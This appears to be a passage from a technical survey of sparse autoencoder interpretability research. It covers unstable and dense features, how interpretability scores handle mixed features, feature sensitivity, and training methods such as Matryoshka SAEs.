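Five SAEs aren't enough to be confident about C, because a feature with a true match probability of 0.3 would have no matches 17% of the time. With 95 other SAEs, it would almost certainly have at least one match.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if $\hat{p}$ is at most 0.05 and stable if it is at least 0.95. With 95 comparisons, an unstable feature has at most 4 matches and a stable one at least 91. They give two sets of figures for this setting, with 8% or 10% of features unstable and 45% or 52% stable. The average $\hat{p}$ was about 0.75.

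This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia. The Pythia study used a different model, a different part of the network, and a dictionary twice as large. It also required the encoder directions to match, which Gerasimov and colleagues didn't.

The unstable share varied a lot between settings:

- In GPT-2, it fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10.
- In Gemma 2 2B, it was never above about 4%, but one SAE for Pythia-160M reached 47%.
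- In GPT-2 layer 7, it fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. So more data doesn't remove all the instability.
- Raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased it from 5% to 12%.

The last result complicates the advice to use a higher L0 to separate mixed features, because a higher L0 may separate some concepts while increasing the number of equally good ways the SAE can describe others.

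### What unstable features do

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. (Paulo and Belrose found a less consistent pattern. The features that fired most often appeared in all nine of their SAEs, but many unshared features also fired more often than the typical shared one.)

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much stable and unstable features contribute by setting random features from each group to zero. They masked four unstable features for every stable one, in separate runs, because unstable features fire less often. Based on average firing rates, the masked unstable features fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the masked stable ones. Masking the unstable features still had much less effect on the reconstruction, and on the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

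This is good evidence that a typical unstable feature does little on an average token. It's weaker evidence that the feature does nothing, because a large effect on a few rare words would barely change the average.

Many unstable features do seem to respond to rare words or parts of words. A language model wrote labels for the features, and Gerasimov and colleagues counted words in the labels that scored above 0.7 on detection:

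| Word in the label | Unstable features | Stable features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |

A typical unstable feature had the label 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', while a stable one had 'the phrase "so as to"'. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy, on a balanced test of 100 labels.

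A feature that tracks "starts with *Tor*" is clear, even if the concept isn't very interesting. Other labels are more doubtful. One describes names or parts of names with some stylistic or sound pattern, but its examples are "Alfred", "styl", "transc" and "University", so the feature looks more mixed or noisy.

The 0.7 filter doesn't rule out such cases. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, 12 of the 14 test passages for each label came from methods that favour activating passages, and only two were random. A model that always answered "yes" could therefore score about 0.86. So the counts show that labels for the two groups differ, but not how many unstable features track a substring.

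### Different axes for the same plane

A feature found by one SAE can be missing from another because nothing in the model corresponds to it, or because the other SAE represents the same information with different features.

Suppose some of a model's activations lie in a plane, and two SAEs each have three features for it. All six decoder directions have length 1, and these are their angles:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
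| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE 1 | 0° | 120° | 240° |
| SAE 2 | 60° | 180° | 300° |

Either set can reach every point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two neighbouring directions. For example, the point $(0.87, 0.50)$ is at 30°. SAE 1 can rebuild it with 1.15 of its 0° feature and 0.58 of its 120° feature, and SAE 2 with 1.15 of its 60° feature and 0.58 of its 300° feature. Both reconstructions are exact, use two features, and have the same sparsity penalty.

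However, the closest directions in the two SAEs are 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is $\cos 60° = 0.5$. None of the features match, although the two SAEs describe the same plane.

These features would also be hard to name. Suppose this plane contains the circle of the days of the week, evenly spaced with Monday at 0°. With ideal encoders, the 0° feature in SAE 1 would fire from Saturday to Wednesday, and the 60° feature in SAE 2 from Sunday to Thursday. Both descriptions would be accurate, but the SAE's random seed, not the model, would determine which days each feature covers.

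Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that this is one reason some features are unstable. They found curved arrangements like this in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, days and colours. When several features cover one curve, someone who inspects them separately may find no meaning or invent a false one. The theory of atomic features assumes that this case does not occur.

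Gerasimov and colleagues looked for something similar in GPT-2 by examining the decoder directions of the unstable features as a group. They first estimated that these directions spread over 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features.

They then found the main directions of the unstable group in one SAE and tested them on the unstable group in another. These directions described the second group almost as well as the first. So the individual unstable features differed between SAEs, but they spanned roughly the same subspace.

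That subspace is large, with very roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, so a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside it. The close agreement on the main directions is therefore more informative than the overlap between the whole subspaces. The result also doesn't show that the subspace contains small planes like the one above.

Artificial data shows that such planes can cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but features for the 20 in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Gerasimov and colleagues say this demonstrates one possible mechanism but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

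### Dense features

Some features fire on nearly every token. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists several that fire on more than 90% of tokens, including one labeled as responding to mentions of climate change. That label is clearly wrong, but the right one is hard to find because almost any passage activates the feature.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether SAE training creates dense features regardless of what the activations contain. They used the common 10% cutoff for density. The main experiment used layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B:

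1. They trained an SAE and found its dense features.
2. They removed the subspace spanned by those features' directions from all the activations.
3. They trained a new SAE on what was left.
4. For comparison, they repeated the last two steps with an equal number of features that weren't dense.

The new SAE learned almost no dense features after the dense subspace was removed, but far more after the other subspace was removed. The result was the same for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

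So dense features depend on a specific part of the model's activations, and an SAE doesn't make new ones wherever it can. But this doesn't show that each dense feature has a meaning. The dense subspace probably contains much more of the variation in the activations than the comparison subspace does. A better comparison would remove the same amount of variation in both cases.

Most of the densest features also come in opposite pairs. Sun and colleagues gave each feature $i$ a score:

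$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $w$ is a feature's encoder direction and $d$ its decoder direction. If another feature's encoder and decoder directions have similarities of −0.96 and −0.95 with these, the score is 0.91. Two nearly identical features would also score high, but Sun and colleagues found no such pairs. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

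This makes sense because activations in these SAEs can't be negative, so, as Nelson and colleagues explain, an SAE needs two features to cover both directions along a line. If the model represents a quantity on every token, one feature can fire when the quantity is above some middle value and the other when it is below. Each could then fire on about half of all tokens.

### What dense features track

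Sun and colleagues found six classes of dense feature in Gemma 2 2B, with an automatic test for each:

| Class | What the features track | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with distance from the relevant boundary above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context | A topic in the current text, which differs between texts | More than 75% of changes caused by steering go in the expected direction |
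| Entropy | A part of the activation that barely affects which token comes next, but can affect the model's confidence | More than 0.2 of the encoder direction lies in the 10 directions with least effect on token scores |
| Letters | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, start with the same character |
| Parts of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
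| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity with that direction above 0.75 |

Several of these classes would look like noise to someone who read only the activating passages. A position feature, for example, does not depend on what the text is about. One paragraph feature did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers added, so it seems to track real paragraph boundaries. Letter features are easy to miss because they concern the next token, and a reader normally sees only the current one highlighted. At layer 25, letter features made up 20% of all dense features.

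The entropy features are the least obvious. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Before predicting, the model rescales its activation vector to a standard size. A large component that barely affects the token scores therefore shrinks the other components, which makes the model less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions of one pair of these features, entropy fell. It fell much less when they kept the scaling fixed, which supports this explanation. But removing some other features in this class barely changed entropy.

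The part-of-speech class may explain feature 5132 in GPT-2, which fired on "foot", "church", "kick" and "dance" regardless of the word's sense. All of these are nouns or verbs, so the feature could be distinguishing content words from function words. Testing it on articles and prepositions would be one way to check.

The last class is defined more by the direction of its features than by their meaning. A feature aligned with the direction of greatest variation may help reconstruction, but Sun and colleagues couldn't immediately interpret most of these features.

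Altogether, they explained less than half of the dense features. They suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse concepts. Others could be arbitrary axes of a dense subspace, as in the plane example, because training for sparsity barely favors one set of axes over another when all the underlying quantities are present on most tokens. The position features show signs of this, since those that track sentences are hard to separate from those that track paragraphs.

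### A consistent role without a fixed meaning

The context features, which Sun and colleagues call context-binding, don't fit the usual idea of a feature with one meaning. In a text about a casino, one feature of an opposite pair in layer 12 fired on facts about the casino, and the other fired on the search for a buyer. In a different text, the first fired on healthcare and the second on a press conference.

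Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a slot that holds whichever topic is active. To test this, they had Gemma continue a text normally and then with each feature of a pair added. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to what the first or the second feature had responded to earlier in that text. When adding a feature changed the judgement, they checked whether the change was in the expected direction.

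For one pair in layer 13, this happened 81.5% of the time. If the features had no consistent effect, the figure would be around 50%. So the features influence the topic, at least for the best pairs.

The judge could rarely identify the same effect using examples from other texts. For the casino pair, it labelled 4% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text and 71% when given examples from other texts. The other top pairs gave similar results.

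That difference is weaker evidence for a register than it seems. A continuation resembles the text it continues, so it would be harder to compare with examples from an unrelated text, whatever the feature does. The pair might have a fixed but abstract meaning, such as background information versus new events, which Sun and colleagues say is difficult to rule out.

If the register explanation is right, no list of topics could predict the feature on a new text, so it would look noisy by the definitions used so far. But a researcher could read the first half of a text, describe what activates the feature there, and use that description to predict its activations in the second half. If this worked in most texts, the feature would have a consistent role even though its topic changed from text to text. Testing labels only on passages from different texts would not reveal this role.

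### When "noise" is the right word

A feature can be readable even if it is an accident of training. The Supreme Court feature may exist in only one of nine SAEs, but its label works fairly well. The context features seem meaningless across texts, but they affect what the model writes, so an unreadable feature isn't necessarily an accident of training.

A feature that reappears across seeds isn't necessarily clear either. Hedging lowers the loss, so it could produce the same mixture with every seed. An equal blend of two concepts can also pass the 0.7 threshold, as it can in comparisons across dictionary sizes.

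"Noise" is most appropriate for a feature that has no predictable pattern and that the model gives the SAE no reason to learn. Showing this would take several kinds of evidence:

- No description predicts its activations on new passages, including descriptions based on spelling, position, the next token or the topics of the current text.
- Its direction rarely reappears with other seeds, even when the SAEs have plenty of training data.
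- A few features from another SAE can't rebuild its direction any better than they could rebuild a random one. Otherwise, it may be a different axis for something that both SAEs represent.
- Removing it affects the model's predictions no more than removing an equally strong component in a random direction.

None of these studies applies all four tests to the same features, so the number of noise features is unknown, but the second test alone sets an upper limit. In the GPT-2 SAE at layer 7, 8% to 10% of features were unstable, so at most that many could be noise in this sense. The limit would be 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and 47% in the worst Pythia SAE.

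In hand counts for other SAEs, readers couldn't identify a pattern in about 45% to 78% of features. Those SAEs come from different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap suggests that many features readers can't interpret would reappear with a new seed and are therefore unlikely to be just accidents of training.

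## How well interpretability scores detect mixed features

Interpretability scores measure how well a label predicts a feature's activations, not how many concepts the feature responds to. A mixed feature can therefore get a high score if its label lists all of its concepts, or if the label names only one and the others rarely appear in the test passages.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In detection, a language model reads a feature's label and predicts which passages activate the feature. Zhang and Wang describe two other common methods, simulation and fuzzing.

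Simulation is the oldest of the three. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 to score labels for neurons. A language model uses the label to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new text, as a whole number from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had a label that scored 0.8 or more.

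Simulation is slow because it predicts a number for every token. In 2024, EleutherAI, an open research group, developed a faster system that uses detection and fuzzing. Scoring five examples took about 4 seconds with these methods and 74 seconds with simulation.

In fuzzing, the language model receives passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A typical test uses 50 correctly marked passages and 20 incorrectly marked ones.

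Fuzzing can catch errors that detection misses. Suppose a feature fires only on the Latin names in descriptions of species, but its label is "descriptions of species". The passages fit the label, so detection may give it a high score. In fuzzing, the label gives the model no reason to expect the marks on the names. But every passage in the fuzzing test activates the feature, so the test can't show whether a label also fits passages where the feature doesn't fire.

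Simulation is bad at detecting a weak second concept because strong activations have the most influence on a correlation. Suppose the beetles-and-wars feature fires on 44 of 1,000 tokens, at strength 8 on 24 tokens about species and strength 3 on 20 tokens about wars. A model given the label "species" predicts 8 on the species tokens and 0 everywhere else. The correlation is 0.95, although the label misses almost half of the active tokens. If the feature fired equally strongly on both subjects, the correlation would be 0.73.

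Detection scoring weights every passage equally, so it can reveal a second concept that activates the feature weakly if the test includes enough weakly activating passages. In EleutherAI's tests, a combined detection and fuzzing score correlated with simulation scores at 0.61, so the methods only partly agree.

### How the test passages change the score

In the invented sample used earlier, 41 of the 50 passages that activated the beetles-and-wars feature most strongly were about species. Across the whole activation range, only 48% were. Suppose a researcher tests the label "species" on 50 activating passages and 50 random passages that don't activate the feature, and that the language model applies the label perfectly:

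| Test passages | Model predicts "active" | Model predicts "silent" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 strongest activating passages | 41 | 9 |
| 50 activating passages from the whole range | 24 | 26 |
| 50 random passages, feature silent | 0 | 50 |

With the same feature and label, the model gets 91 out of 100 right when the activating passages are the strongest ones, and 74 when they come from the whole range of activation strengths.

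Two other labels do even better. The label "species or wars" names both concepts, while "encyclopedic subjects" is too broad. Suppose three of the random passages are about other encyclopedic subjects, such as rivers:

| Label | Score on strongest passages | Score on the whole range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Species | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Species or wars | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Encyclopedic subjects | 0.95 | 0.91 |

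The broad label scores well because the passages where it is wrong, such as those about rivers or composers, are rare in random text. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI raised a similar objection to simulation. A label such as "stop" can score highly for a feature that fires only on "don't stop" or "can't stop".

A high detection score on passages from the feature's whole activation range is good evidence that the label predicts the feature on ordinary text, but not that the feature responds to only one concept. Zhang and Wang point out that a feature that responds to five unrelated concepts can score as well as a single-concept feature if its label lists all five.

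A low score is ambiguous too. The label "species" scores 0.74 here because the feature is mixed, but the label "beetles" could get the same score on a clear feature for all insects because the label is too narrow. A noisy feature could also score 0.74 if the label fit about half of its activating passages.

Reporting the score separately for each quarter of the activation range would help detect mixed features. The label "species" would get 0.91 on the strongest quarter and 0.60 on the weakest, where only 10 of the 50 activating passages are about species. A drop like this doesn't prove that the feature is mixed, because weak activations may just be noisy, but it shows where to look for a second concept.

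Many published scores are weighted towards strong activations. For example, SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAEs and tests, scores each label on a mix of the passages that activate the feature most strongly, random passages, and passages sampled with a preference for strong activations.

### Feature sensitivity

A feature can also fail to activate on text that fits its label. Detection rarely reveals this, because the test uses passages that activate the feature and random passages, few of which fit the label.

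Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this directly. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to the text that already activates it, and estimate it in three steps:

1. They collect 15 short passages that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest ones, and the other five are a sample that favours strong activations.
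2. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads these passages and writes 10 new ones like them.
3. They run the new passages through the original model and the SAE, and calculate the share that activate the feature.

The model that writes the new passages isn't given a label, so a bad label can't lower the score. This matters for features like the one that fires on "under someone's belt" but has the label "belt". Because the label is bad, passages written from it fail to activate the feature strongly. In early trials, including automatic labels in the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the features. Tian and colleagues think this was because the labels were sometimes too general.

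They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection for Gemma 2. After exclusions, 2,061 features remained, and most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those activated on no more than a fifth. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24.

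The new passages might have been poor imitations, so human raters compared some of them with the originals without knowing which kind they were rating. They judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. So most of the failures seem to be failures of the features. There are some exceptions, possibly including three of the eight features with high interpretability scores and a sensitivity of zero. Their new passages began with the triggering words, so the lack of earlier context may have caused the failures.

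The exclusions are a bigger limitation. A feature had to activate in at least 15 places in 2 million tokens, which removed rare features. It also had to activate on at least 90% of its example passages after Tian and colleagues cut them to about 10 tokens on either side of the activating token, which removed features that need more context. These exclusions removed about 79% of an initial sample of 10,000 features. The 6% figure therefore applies to fairly common features that need little context, and the rate for other features could be quite different.

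Exclusions also complicate the comparison between dictionary sizes. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The 90% rule alone removed 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the larger ones, so the true decline is steeper if the excluded features are less sensitive than the rest. The decline persisted when Tian and colleagues changed the cut-off and when they adjusted for how often features fire. Sensitivity also fell as dictionary size increased in seven types of smaller SAE from SAEBench, where exclusions averaged 35%.

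Absorption probably explains part of this, because it makes general features miss specific cases and is more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Sensitivity was also lower in sparser SAEs (those with a lower L0), which is consistent with this explanation.

Sensitivity doesn't detect mixed features. In the earlier invented test, the beetles-and-wars feature fired on 88 of 100 new species passages and 79 of 100 new war passages, so its sensitivity would be between about 0.79 and 0.88 whatever mix of the two subjects the language model wrote about.

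### Ranking passages and weighting features

Zhang and Wang propose a different score, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). It changes both the test and the choice of features.

Most evaluations give every feature the same weight, although a few features make up much of the activity on any input. Zhang and Wang define the dominance of feature $i$ on input $x$ as its share of the total activation:

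$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If only two features are active, with strengths of 2.0 and 0.5, their dominance is 80% and 20%. The method averages each feature's dominance over many inputs, ranks the features by that average and divides them into quarters. It then tests 20 features from each quarter.

For each feature, a language model writes a short label based on the 20 passages that activate the feature most strongly. It then answers 20 questions about other passages. Each question shows one passage with high activation, one with medium and one with low, and the model must rank them using only the label. The score, called perfect-ranking accuracy, is the share of questions in which the model ranks all three correctly. Random guessing would score about 17%.

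Ranking tests whether a label predicts the strength of an activation, which detection ignores. To show this, Zhang and Wang created 80 artificial features, each with a correct label and a label that swapped the strong and medium cases. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A test based on predicting activation strengths in bins, much like simulation, did so for 67, and tests based on detection or fuzzing did so for at most 22. Both labels described the same passages as activating the feature, so detection had almost no way to distinguish them.

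A label can rank passages well by how strongly they activate a feature and still miss one of the feature's concepts. Suppose a feature responds to beetles and wars, and passages about a beetle, a fern and a siege activate it strongly, moderately and weakly. The label "species" correctly puts the siege last, but it also implies that the feature shouldn't respond to sieges at all. A second concept that always activates the feature more weakly than the first therefore does little harm to the ranking score.

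### How much worse are the dominant features?

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features had an average perfect-ranking accuracy of 61.8%, compared to 64.1% for the rest. This difference is small, about half a question out of the 20 for each feature, and 35% of the SAEs didn't show it. The p-value is very low (about $7 \times 10^{-8}$) mostly because there are so many SAEs.

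The results behind this average varied by type of SAE. In the three types that directly fix how many features are active, the dominant features did worse than the rest by 4.0 to 5.9 percentage points. In two other types, Gated and JumpReLU, they did slightly better. Zhang and Wang suggest that those SAEs had too many active features for dominance to mean much. The typical Gated SAE had more active features (L0) than the activation vector had entries.

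The size of the gap also depends heavily on which language models write and apply the labels. For six SAEs, Zhang and Wang compared Mistral-7B, the small model used in the main study, with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model that wrote the labels | Model that ranked the passages | Gap for dominant features (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | −11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mistral-7B | −3.3 |
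| Mistral-7B | GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | −18.8 |

All four gaps are in the same direction, but the largest is almost six times the smallest. These SAEs also had an unusually large gap to begin with. The result makes the direction more credible, but it also makes both 2.3 and 18.8 points unreliable estimates of how much worse dominant features are.

Detection may miss the gap between dominant features and others. Two SAEs were selected because their dominant features had scored 11.8 and 9.5 points lower than other features on ranking. On a test similar to detection, the dominant features scored 0.1 and 0.4 points higher. Their labels seem to predict when the features fire about as well as other labels do, but to be worse at predicting how strongly.

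It's less clear that mixing is the cause. If dominant features scored badly because their short labels left out some of their concepts, longer labels should raise their scores more than those of other features. Zhang and Wang tried limits of 15, 30 and 60 words on 28 SAEs, and the gap hardly changed (4.5, 4.1 and 4.8 points). This is only weak evidence against mixing, because the labels already averaged 23 words under the 15-word limit, and Mistral-7B may not have used the extra space to list more concepts.

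Another possible cause is that many dominant features are also dense, and a short label based on a few passages could easily miss what a dense feature tracks. When Zhang and Wang compared dominant features with others that fired about equally often, a gap of about 2 points remained, so firing frequency alone doesn't explain the gap. They acknowledge that the two groups could still track different kinds of concept.

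Artificial data with 128 known concepts gives more direct evidence. In 71 of 105 SAEs, the dominant features distinguished significantly less clearly between their best-matching concept and the second best. Zhang and Wang also measured how well each feature's activations matched a single concept, and how well they matched "either of two concepts":

| Features | Average correlation with best single concept | Average correlation with best "either of two" |
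| --- | --- | --- |
| Most dominant quarter | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| The rest | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Dominant features and the others both matched two alternative concepts better than one, as mixed features should. Allowing a second concept raised the correlation by 38% for dominant features and 33% for the others, a small difference. In a related test, a score of 1 meant a feature fired only when its best concept was present, and 0 meant the feature and concept were unrelated. Dominant features averaged about 0.09 and the others about 0.11. Most features in both groups were far from tracking one concept on this data, which matters more than the difference between the groups.

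Zhang and Wang describe some SAEs as functionally polysemantic even though they appear monosemantic on existing measures. The ranking gap alone is too small and too hard to interpret to support this claim. But it does support their advice to report scores separately for dominant features, since mistakes about those features affect more of any explanation built from the SAE.

### Auditing the scores against a theory

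Mencattini and colleagues used their theory of the tradeoff between L0, reconstruction error and polysemanticity to test whether existing scores behave as a measure of mixing should. They compared pairs of SAEs in which one was lower on at least one of L0 and reconstruction error and no higher on the other. They argue that this SAE should be more polysemantic, because mixing is how it achieves this combination of L0 and error.

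Automatic interpretability scores moved in the opposite direction on 89% of these pairs for TopK SAEs trained on Gemma, and on 99% for ReLU SAEs. A score unrelated to mixing would do so on about 50%. Of the nine SAEBench measures in the audit, only three moved in the opposite direction on fewer than 50% of pairs for the TopK SAEs, and only one did for the ReLU SAEs. The lowest rate was 35% on TopK SAEs, for a measure based on training simple classifiers on a few features. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that automatic interpretability scores may be unreliable measures of polysemanticity.

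That conclusion is reasonable, but the audit is weak evidence for it, because the theorem concerns the cleanest SAE possible within given limits, while the audit compares SAEs that people trained. Suppose the lowest possible polysemanticity is 0.2 under the tighter limits and 0.1 under the looser ones. Training could produce an SAE with 0.25 under the tighter limits and one with 0.4 under the looser ones. A perfect measure of mixing would then fail the audit on this pair.

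Dictionary size is another problem. Among TopK SAEs of the same size, a lower L0 normally means a higher reconstruction error, so neither SAE has tighter limits on both. Most pairs in the audit therefore probably compare a larger SAE with tighter limits to a smaller SAE with looser ones. A larger SAE has less need to mix concepts, so it could be both cleaner and more accurate. If so, the audit would count a correctly high interpretability score for the larger SAE as an error.

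Mencattini and colleagues don't report whether their pairs mix sizes or explain how they turned scores where higher is better into measures of polysemanticity. Using such a score without reversing it would make results that agree with the theory appear to contradict it. A more informative audit would use artificial data, where the true amount of mixing is known, and check whether each score tracks it.

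Across 246 SAEs from SAEBench, Zhang and Wang found that automatic interpretability scores tended to be higher when the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions less well (correlation −0.66). Sparser SAEs, which have a lower L0, usually reconstruct less accurately, so the scores may partly favour them. If too low an L0 causes features to mix, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue, the SAE with the best score could have more mixed features than those with lower scores.

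### Labels for an untrained network

Even an accurate label for a clear feature doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights also produced features with plausible labels. (The transformer is the type of network behind almost all current language models.)

A network with random weights still turns different words into different activation vectors, and an SAE can learn features that separate them. If one of those features fires on the word "beetle", then "the word *beetle*" is an accurate label and should score well, even though the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

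The result makes a high average score weak evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned, though it is no reason to think that the labels of a trained model's features are wrong. A researcher could train a second SAE the same way on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the two sets of scores. The comparison would be most useful for features whose labels name something more abstract than a word, because those features are harder to explain by the input alone.

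## Training methods meant to produce cleaner features

Several new training methods target a specific cause of mixing. Most improve some measure of clarity but make reconstruction slightly worse, and so far only Matryoshka training has clearly done well in a test against known concepts.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, target splitting and absorption. They divide the list of features into nested groups, like Russian dolls, and require each group to reconstruct the activation vector by itself:

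$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ features. The full loss also has a term that helps revive dead features. Their largest SAEs had 65,536 features, and the groups were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and all 65,536.

The insect and beetle example shows the effect. As before, 30% of vectors contain only "insect", 10% contain both concepts and 60% contain neither. The SAE now has two features, and the nested loss adds the error of the first feature alone to the error of both together:

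| Features | L0 | Error, first feature alone | Error, both features | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absorbed: "insect but not beetle", and "insect plus beetle" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Clean: "insect", and "beetle" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First feature is 0.99 insect and 0.16 beetle | 0.50 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.084 |

An ordinary loss measures error only for both features together, so the absorbed version, being sparser, has a lower loss than the clean one. Under the nested loss, the absorbed version has the highest error because its first feature doesn't fire on beetles.

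However, the total error is lowest when the first feature has a little "beetle" mixed in. That feature by itself is an SAE that is too small, so it hedges, although less than in the earlier one-feature SAE, where it contained 0.28 of "beetle". So one would expect Matryoshka training to reduce absorption but leave some hedging in the early features.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. Both SAEs used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and had an L0 of 40:

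| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The unexplained variance rose from 28% to 30%, and training took about 50% longer. At higher L0s, both types affected the model's next-token predictions about equally.

Matryoshka SAEs also did better than all six alternatives on two tests of how precisely turning off features affects classifiers. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers turn off the features most relevant to one class of text and check whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), they turn off features that carry an unwanted cue, such as gender in a classifier for professions.

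Matryoshka SAEs' automatic interpretability scores were only about as good as those of BatchTopK SAEs. This isn't surprising, because a feature whose exceptions have been absorbed by other features already looks clear from the passages that activate it. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, an ordinary SAE's feature for female words didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE also had a "Lily" feature, but its general feature for female words still fired on the name.

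None of these measures counts features that respond to unrelated subjects. Meng and colleagues saw no coherent pattern for most of the features they sampled from the Gemma Scope 2 SAE, which was also trained with an objective that gives priority to early features. This kind of training therefore doesn't make every feature readable.

### A test with known concepts

SynthSAEBench allows a more direct test, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know the true concepts in its artificial data. They arranged 10,880 of the 16,384 concepts in hierarchies and added correlations. Each of their five types of SAE had only 4,096 features, too few to give every concept its own.

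Each feature was matched to the concept whose direction fit it best, then scored on how well its firing predicted that concept. A feature that fired whenever either of two equally common concepts was present would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1, at about 0.88, and their directions matched the true ones most closely. Their reconstruction was relatively poor despite this, so the gain that Bussmann and colleagues found on Gemma probably reflects cleaner features. Their lead shrank at low L0s, apparently because many features died. It persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the hierarchies, which might seem to favour Matryoshka training.

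Even so, ordinary classifiers trained with the correct answers reached an average F1 of 0.974. The best SAE was still far from that.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite result. They choose features one at a time, picking whichever best fits what remains of the activation vector. This gave the best reconstruction of the five types but poor F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same concepts into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed activations better, but their features got worse. The SAEs seem to have relied on accidental overlaps between concept directions. A new architecture with lower reconstruction error may therefore have features that are less clear.

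*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data and adds, as controls, a perfect SAE built from the first 4,096 true directions and three deliberately damaged SAEs. A score that measures how clean features are should rank the perfect SAE first and the damaged ones last.

### Penalties on decoder directions

Because overlap between decoder directions can be a sign of mixing, some methods penalise it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds a term to the loss which, for directions of length 1, amounts to

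$$\lambda \sum_{i > j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

plus a constant. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead penalises overlap between the encoder direction of one general feature and the decoder direction of another, to discourage duplicates such as several features for "dog".

Low overlap between feature directions doesn't guarantee clean features. If the directions for "species" and "war" are perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, then $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ are also perpendicular. A dictionary with those two directions has no overlap penalty, even though each direction mixes the two concepts equally.

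The penalty can also damage clean features. If the model's own directions for "beetle" and "fern" are 60° apart, making the two features perpendicular would move each about 15° away from its correct direction. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine similarity can't be lower than about 0.035.

In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalises a feature when a few shared directions can together reconstruct it, even if it doesn't overlap much with any one of them. For example, an equal blend of eight perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with each, but all eight together reconstruct it exactly.

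The method trains two SAEs together. The main one reconstructs the language model's activations. The smaller meta-SAE, like the one Leask and colleagues used, reconstructs the main SAE's decoder directions. If $\hat{d}_i$ is its reconstruction of $d_i$, the penalty for feature $i$ is

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|d_i - \hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

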